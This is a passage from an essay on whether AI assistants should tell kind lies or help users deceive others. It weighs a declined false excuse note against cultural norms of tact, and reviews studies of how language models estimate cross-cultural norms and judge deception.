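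An experiment by Levine and Schweitzer, which Jensen and colleagues cite, gives a rough idea of how people weigh the two errors. On a 7-point scale of morality, participants rated helpful truths 5.59, helpful lies 4.80, harmful truths 4.31 and harmful lies 3.16. Telling the truth when a lie would have helped therefore loses 0.49 points (4.80 − 4.31), and lying when the truth would have helped loses 2.43 (5.59 − 3.16), about five times as much. With that weighting, the assistant would have to guess right about 83% of the time before kind lies did more good than harm. This figure is only illustrative, partly because the harmful lie also earned the liar an extra 25 cents, so participants were probably condemning some greed as well as the lie.

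The argument for a fixed rule therefore depends on how much an assistant can find out. Jensen and colleagues report that people approve of lying to someone who has dementia, who is in shock or grief, or who no longer has time to act on the truth. A friend in the room can usually see whether any of these applies, but an assistant typically has only what the user has typed and often can't check it. It could ask whether the user owns another suit, but participants thought this question would probably reveal the colleague's opinion of the current one. People also tend to overestimate how much the truth will hurt and underestimate how much it will help, so an assistant that learned from their judgments might have the same bias.

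An assistant that remembers months of conversation may know some users as well as a colleague would, and its guesses about them should be better. But its mistakes are also likely to repeat. If it mistakes a certain way of writing for distress, it may mislead everyone who writes that way, whereas a friend who misreads someone misleads only that person.

Kind lies also make honest praise less useful. Suppose that another million people ask about suits that do look good. If the assistant always tells the truth, everyone who hears that a suit looks good can rely on it. If it tells kind lies and guesses right 75% of the time, 1,550,000 people hear that their suit looks good, and it is true for only about 65% of them. A friend's white lie can stay secret for years, but developers publish their rules, so users could learn that the assistant sometimes gives compliments only to be kind. People whose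 suits do look good would then lose the reassurance of an honest compliment.

### A note to a cousin's teacher

Users also ask assistants to help them lie to other people. Suppose a user says that her cousin Leo missed an essay deadline because he was at a concert, and asks for a note telling his teacher that he had a fever. The lie would deceive the teacher and benefit Leo. The user is now the insider, because the assistant is working for her, and the teacher is the stranger. The argument about strangers would favour writing the note, and so would loyalty, just as loyalty favours testifying falsely for a friend who was driving too fast.

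If the user signs and sends the note, she is the one who lies to the teacher. The assistant helps her lie but tells nobody anything false, so rules about its own honesty do not settle what it should do. In *Claude's new constitution*, which announces its rules for Claude, Anthropic asks for both high standards of honesty and nuanced reasoning in weighing the values at stake. A request like this seems to call for the nuanced reasoning. The user's explicit instructions override OpenAI's default against misleading third parties, but she may break the company's usage policies by sending the note. The assistant would play a larger part if it sent the note itself from her email account.

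The strongest reason against writing the note is that the teacher may use the same assistant, and she might ask it whether Leo's excuse is plausible. An assistant that takes each user's side against outsiders will work against any user who is the outsider in someone else's conversation. A friend can be loyal to Leo without this problem because she is not also the teacher's friend. If assistants wrote such notes for everyone, teachers would also have more reason to doubt pupils who really were ill.

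The assistant could still write that Leo did not hand in his essay on Friday, that he is sorry, and that he would like to know whether Monday is too late. This note would be true. It would leave out the concert but would not claim that Leo had a fever. A user who thinks that family comes first may not find this much help, and she can easily write the false version herself. She would lose a few minutes because of the refusal, which is much less than the passenger's friend would lose if nobody lied for him.

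The answer changes if she never mentions the concert and asks only for a note saying that Leo had a fever. Most people who ask for such a note probably have a sick child or relative, and an assistant that demanded proof would insult them to catch a few liars. The answer also changes if the user wants to tell her cousin's violent former husband that the cousin has moved abroad. He is as much a stranger as the teacher, but the lie protects someone from serious harm. Jensen and colleagues expect the preference for unconditional honesty to weaken when a lie would be extraordinarily helpful, as when a murderer at the door asks where his victim is.

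### Whose manners?

One objection to a rule against kind falsehoods is that it imposes one culture's manners on everybody. According to the article in Communication Currents, people in group-minded cultures tend to see protecting another person's image as a moral duty, so a lie that does this may be the most moral choice. By that standard, an assistant that accurately tells a user her speech was poor has behaved badly.

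The developers' rules also cover more than false statements. Anthropic rejects deliberately vague answers that placate people, and OpenAI treats some omissions as lies. The rules are so closer to the judgment of the independent-minded people who found the reply "When is lunch?" highly deceptive than to that of the group-minded people who did not.

One reply to this objection is that tact does not require falsehood. Communication Currents gives the example of a Japanese businessman who asks an American colleague about his weak presentation and hears, "It was really disorganized. What happened?" The colleague could have been honest without being rude. An assistant could tell the businessman that his last example was clear and that the audience would have followed the rest more easily if he had begun with the result. In a harder case from OpenAI's own examples, a distressed user believes that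 newscasters are reading her thoughts. The recommended answer expresses sympathy for her stress and suggests that she talk to a clinician or someone she trusts, but does not agree that the newscasters are targeting her.

This reply answers the charge of rudeness well, but it is less convincing where people expect no criticism at all, however gentle. In such places, praise for a weak presentation may be a courtesy that neither side takes literally, like a guest's thanks for a terrible party, and so it may not be a lie. But the same words can deceive a listener who follows other conventions. When the American in the article gives a weak presentation herself, her Japanese colleague tells her that she tried her best and that this is what really counts, and she begins to doubt that she can trust him to evaluate anything.

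An assistant would have to know which kind of listener it had. It could guess from the user's name or language, but people from the same country differ. OpenAI also asks its assistant not to treat people differently because of irrelevant personal details. OpenAI's example is a geometry proof that should get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. An assistant that praised Maria's proof more warmly because it guessed that her culture expected praise would give her worse information than it gave Mike.

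An assistant that does not know the user has good reason to avoid false statements, but less reason to avoid every polite evasion. Someone who asks about her clothes and hears "When is lunch?" can ask again or draw her own conclusion, but being told she looks wonderful gives her a reason to stop asking. OpenAI lets users change the default by explicit instruction, which helps those who want blunter or gentler answers in general. It does little for those who want an occasional white lie, because they will not believe a compliment they had to request in writing.

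## Whether language models know how cultures differ

Even if an AI assistant should adapt its honesty to each user's culture, it could do so only if the language model behind it (the program that produces its answers) could predict which lies people in that culture accept. A model's training text may include plenty of advice on Japanese manners but not show whether Japanese people forgive a false excuse more readily than Brazilians do. Researchers have tested models on many everyday norms in different countries, but apparently not on norms about lying.

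### Four models and 90 societies

The human data for the largest of these tests come from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025). In this survey, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate it is to do 15 ordinary things in ten situations, such as singing on a bus or arguing at a funeral. Lying is not one of the 15 behaviours, and the survey doesn't specify whether the people present are friends or strangers, although most passengers on a bus are strangers.

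In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to estimate the average rating that people in each society would give each scenario, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). A model can get cultural differences wrong by making societies look too alike, or by mixing up which societies are strict and which are lenient. The ratings in this table are invented.

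| | Survey | Model that shrinks the differences | Model that also mixes up the societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Country B | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Country C | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Spread, relative to the survey | 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correlation with the survey | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Doubling the first model's estimates would make them exactly right, but no rescaling could correct the second model's. The real models made both kinds of error. In the table below, spread is the standard deviation across societies, and the two middle columns give averages over the 150 scenarios.

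| Model | Spread, relative to the survey | Correlation across societies | Average error in points | Average bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.87 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.93 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.68 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.85 | −0.44 |

The models estimated differences between societies that were less than half as large as those in the survey. The negative bias means that the models overestimated how strict people are. Some of the mismatch comes from chance error in the survey, but correcting for this raises the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

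The models were much better at estimating which things people within a single society mind more than at estimating which societies mind a given thing most. Within a society, their estimates correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87 across the 150 scenarios. If the same is true of lying, a model might correctly estimate that people everywhere prefer kind lies to selfish ones, but still be poor at predicting where people are most lenient about deceiving a stranger.

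It would not help to stretch the models' estimates until the differences between societies were the right size. Suppose that a model gets the worldwide average for a scenario right. If the variance of the survey ratings across societies is 1, the model's spread is c and its correlation with the survey is r, then its mean squared error is:

1 + c² − 2cr

A model that gave every society the same rating would have an error of 1. GPT-5's error, calculated from its averages, is 1 + 0.49² − 2 × 0.49 × 0.27, or 0.98, and doubling its estimated differences between societies would raise the error to 1.43. By the same calculation, the error is 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are rough because they use averages over very different scenarios, but they suggest that an assistant that ignored culture would usually predict these norms about as well as one that relied on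 these models' estimates.

GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.07 for talking. In general, the models were more accurate about behaviour that people object to as vulgar, and Eriksson and colleagues suggest that this may be because people write more explicitly about cultural differences in such behaviour. People are more likely to find lying inconsiderate than vulgar, and how inconsiderate a behaviour seemed was almost unrelated to the models' accuracy. But books for international managers, such as Trompenaars', discuss loyalty and honesty at length, so models may have more text to learn from about lying than about reading a newspaper.

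Most of the survey's participants were students, and the samples did not represent whole countries. But when GPT-5 estimated the answers of university students specifically, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.30 with the students' ratings, compared with 0.28 for its general estimates. All four models have successors, which may make smaller errors.

### Asking in the local language

The researchers had asked their questions in English, which might have kept the models from using what they had learned from text in other languages. So they repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies, using the survey's translations. The average error fell by only 0.02 to 0.11 points. The correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the estimated differences between societies grew but were still too small.

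Larger differences are an improvement only if they match those in the survey. Using local languages raised the spread of Claude Opus 4.6's estimates from 41% to 82% of the survey's, but raised their correlation with the survey only from 0.24 to 0.29. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a cleaner test because people there answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the differences between the two countries, whether the question was in English or Arabic. An assistant that inferred a user's norms from her writing in Arabic would also miss these differences.

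When the question named no society, three models' answers were closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. An assistant that has no information about a user may therefore answer according to something like its own estimate of American norms. That estimate is not the same as what Americans think, and the models' answers were no closer to the surveyed American norms than to those of several other countries.

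### The same dilemmas in nine languages

Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, asked models for their own moral judgments in different languages. The idea was that people who live with corrupt officials may write about bribery differently from people who don't, and that a model trained on their writing may pick this up. Six models rated characters' decisions from 1 to 5 in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali.

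Fifteen of the stories involved institutions, such as a driver who pays off a police officer. Each had an explicit version, in which the institution is plainly failing, and an ambiguous one, in which contesting the officer's charge sometimes works. Powdthavee also wrote nine control stories, whose morality was not supposed to depend on institutions. Three of these are about deceiving someone close:

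- A person who would rather stay at home tells a close friend that she is too ill to come to his celebration.
- A person tells a close friend that his mediocre creative project is excellent.
- A person with a serious diagnosis tells a partner who wants children that everything is fine.

Three more control stories involve a conflict between loyalty and honesty. In one, someone stays silent about a friend's serious mistake at work. In another, someone conceals that a friend has hurt an acquaintance. In the third, someone keeps another person's secret from a friend who would want to know it. These characters keep quiet rather than say anything false, so they do not lie in the sense used here. The last three control stories are about unfair shares. No control story involves lying to a stranger.

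Powdthavee measured how far each story's average rating varied between languages. For the ambiguous stories, the standard deviation across the nine languages averaged 0.18 points. The control stories varied significantly less, and the published effect sizes imply an average of about 0.10. Both figures are small on a scale from 1 to 5. Powdthavee's planned main test, which compared the ambiguous and explicit versions, was not significant (p = 0.086).

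The lower figure for the control stories is also not very stable. An earlier study that Powdthavee reports alongside this one used the same languages and types of control story, but its control stories averaged 0.20 and its stories about institutions 0.19. Models may therefore be no more consistent across languages about deceiving friends than about bribes.

Powdthavee does not give the rating of each control story, and the chart of these ratings does not label the stories. The published averages combine all nine. In the earlier study, for example, four Western models gave the control stories an average of 1.79 when the text was in Mandarin, while DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, gave them 2.12. The models disapproved of these acts on the whole, but the averages do not show whether they were more lenient about praising a friend's project than about hiding a diagnosis.

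### Agreement that may come from training

Even if a model judges a lie the same way in Danish and Bengali, Danes and Bengalis may disagree about it. Powdthavee had no human ratings of the stories to compare with the model's judgments. Other evidence gives reason to doubt that people agree so closely, at least about loyalty and honesty. In Trompenaars' survey, for instance, Americans were far more likely than Chinese respondents to say they would refuse a friend who wanted false testimony.

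The agreement could come from how developers build models. The six models learned mostly from English text, and their developers then trained them to give answers that people approve of. Powdthavee argues that this second stage is meant to produce consistent answers across cultures and can hide differences between languages. Ratings tended to vary less between languages when a story said outright that the institution was failing, which would make sense if words associated with corruption trigger a standard answer. Powdthavee also cites research by Haslett and colleagues, who found that even Chinese-made models answering in Mandarin gave moral judgments closer to those of Western populations than to those of Chinese people.

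The translations may have contributed too. GPT-4o, one of the six models, did most of the translations from English into the nine languages, so a story in Thai may still describe a friendship as an American would.

Some of the agreement may still reflect real agreement among people. Students in the seven-country sample judged helpful lies in similar ways, so a model trained on their writing should too. Finding out how much of the agreement comes from training would require people's ratings of the same stories in the same languages.

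### Changing only who hears the lie

No published study appears to have given a language model the same lie and varied only whether a relative, a friend or a stranger hears it. The closest prompts are in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), where an early model filled in the blank in "Lying is a ___ behavior" and "Lying to a stranger is a ___ behavior". "Normal" was its fifth choice for lying in general and tied for first for lying to a stranger. But "normal" may describe how often people lie to strangers rather than how acceptable it is.

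Other researchers have varied relationships, but not the relationship between a liar and the target. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, made small changes to dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule, such as making the person who needs help a relative instead of a stranger. This changes who benefits from breaking the rule. Most of the 22 models became more willing to break it, as did the 132 people who answered a similar survey. People responded most strongly to the change of relationship, while the models on average responded least to that change and most to a reminder of the good consequences.

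*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on cases in which a witness could report a wrongdoer, who ranged from a stranger to a relative. The models answered three questions about each case: whether reporting is right, whether people do it, and whether the model itself would. On average, the models answered that reporting was right, and that they would do it, more than 90% of the time. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and less often when the wrongdoer was close to them. A test of how models judge lies would therefore have to ask separately what a model finds acceptable and what it predicts people in a given country would accept. An assistant could predict those people's views well and still not use that prediction when it advises a user.

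Such a test could begin with the woman who falsely says that her phone battery is dead. She might say it to her sister, a close friend, an acquaintance, a stranger from her own town or a stranger from a group that hers distrusts. Including both strangers would separate the effect of not knowing someone from the effect of their belonging to a different group. In half the versions she wants to keep the phone to herself, and in the other half she thinks the listener is about to send an angry message that they will regret. This gives ten versions of one story. The researchers would need many such stories, because asking a model about the same one a thousand times shows only how consistent its answers are.

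The stories should also state the motive outright, because a model that misses a kind motive would rate a different lie from the one the researchers had in mind. In *TactfulToM* (2025), models often failed to explain in their own words why a character had told a white lie, though they did better when choosing from a list of reasons.

Researchers would also have to change details that should not matter, such as moving the conversation from a railway platform to a bus stop. If that changes the ratings as much as replacing the sister with a stranger does, the apparent effect of who is lied to may be only an effect of wording. Naming the country in one version and changing the language in another would show which of the two affects the ratings.

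The test would also need people in each country to rate the same stories. If each person rated one version, the test would need about 350 people for each combination of country and target, or 1,400 for two countries and two targets, to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the two countries' gaps. Having each person rate several versions would reduce that number.

A model's score should depend on how well it estimates the gap between targets in each country. Suppose that people in country A find a lie to a stranger 2 points more acceptable than the same lie to a sister, and people in country B make no distinction. A model that estimates gaps of 1.2 and 1.0 has the average gap nearly right, at 1.1 instead of 1.0. But it estimates the difference between the countries at 0.2 points instead of 2, and an assistant that relied on it would treat users in both countries almost alike.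 The researchers should also keep the human ratings unpublished until they have tested the models, since a model could otherwise repeat ratings from its training text.
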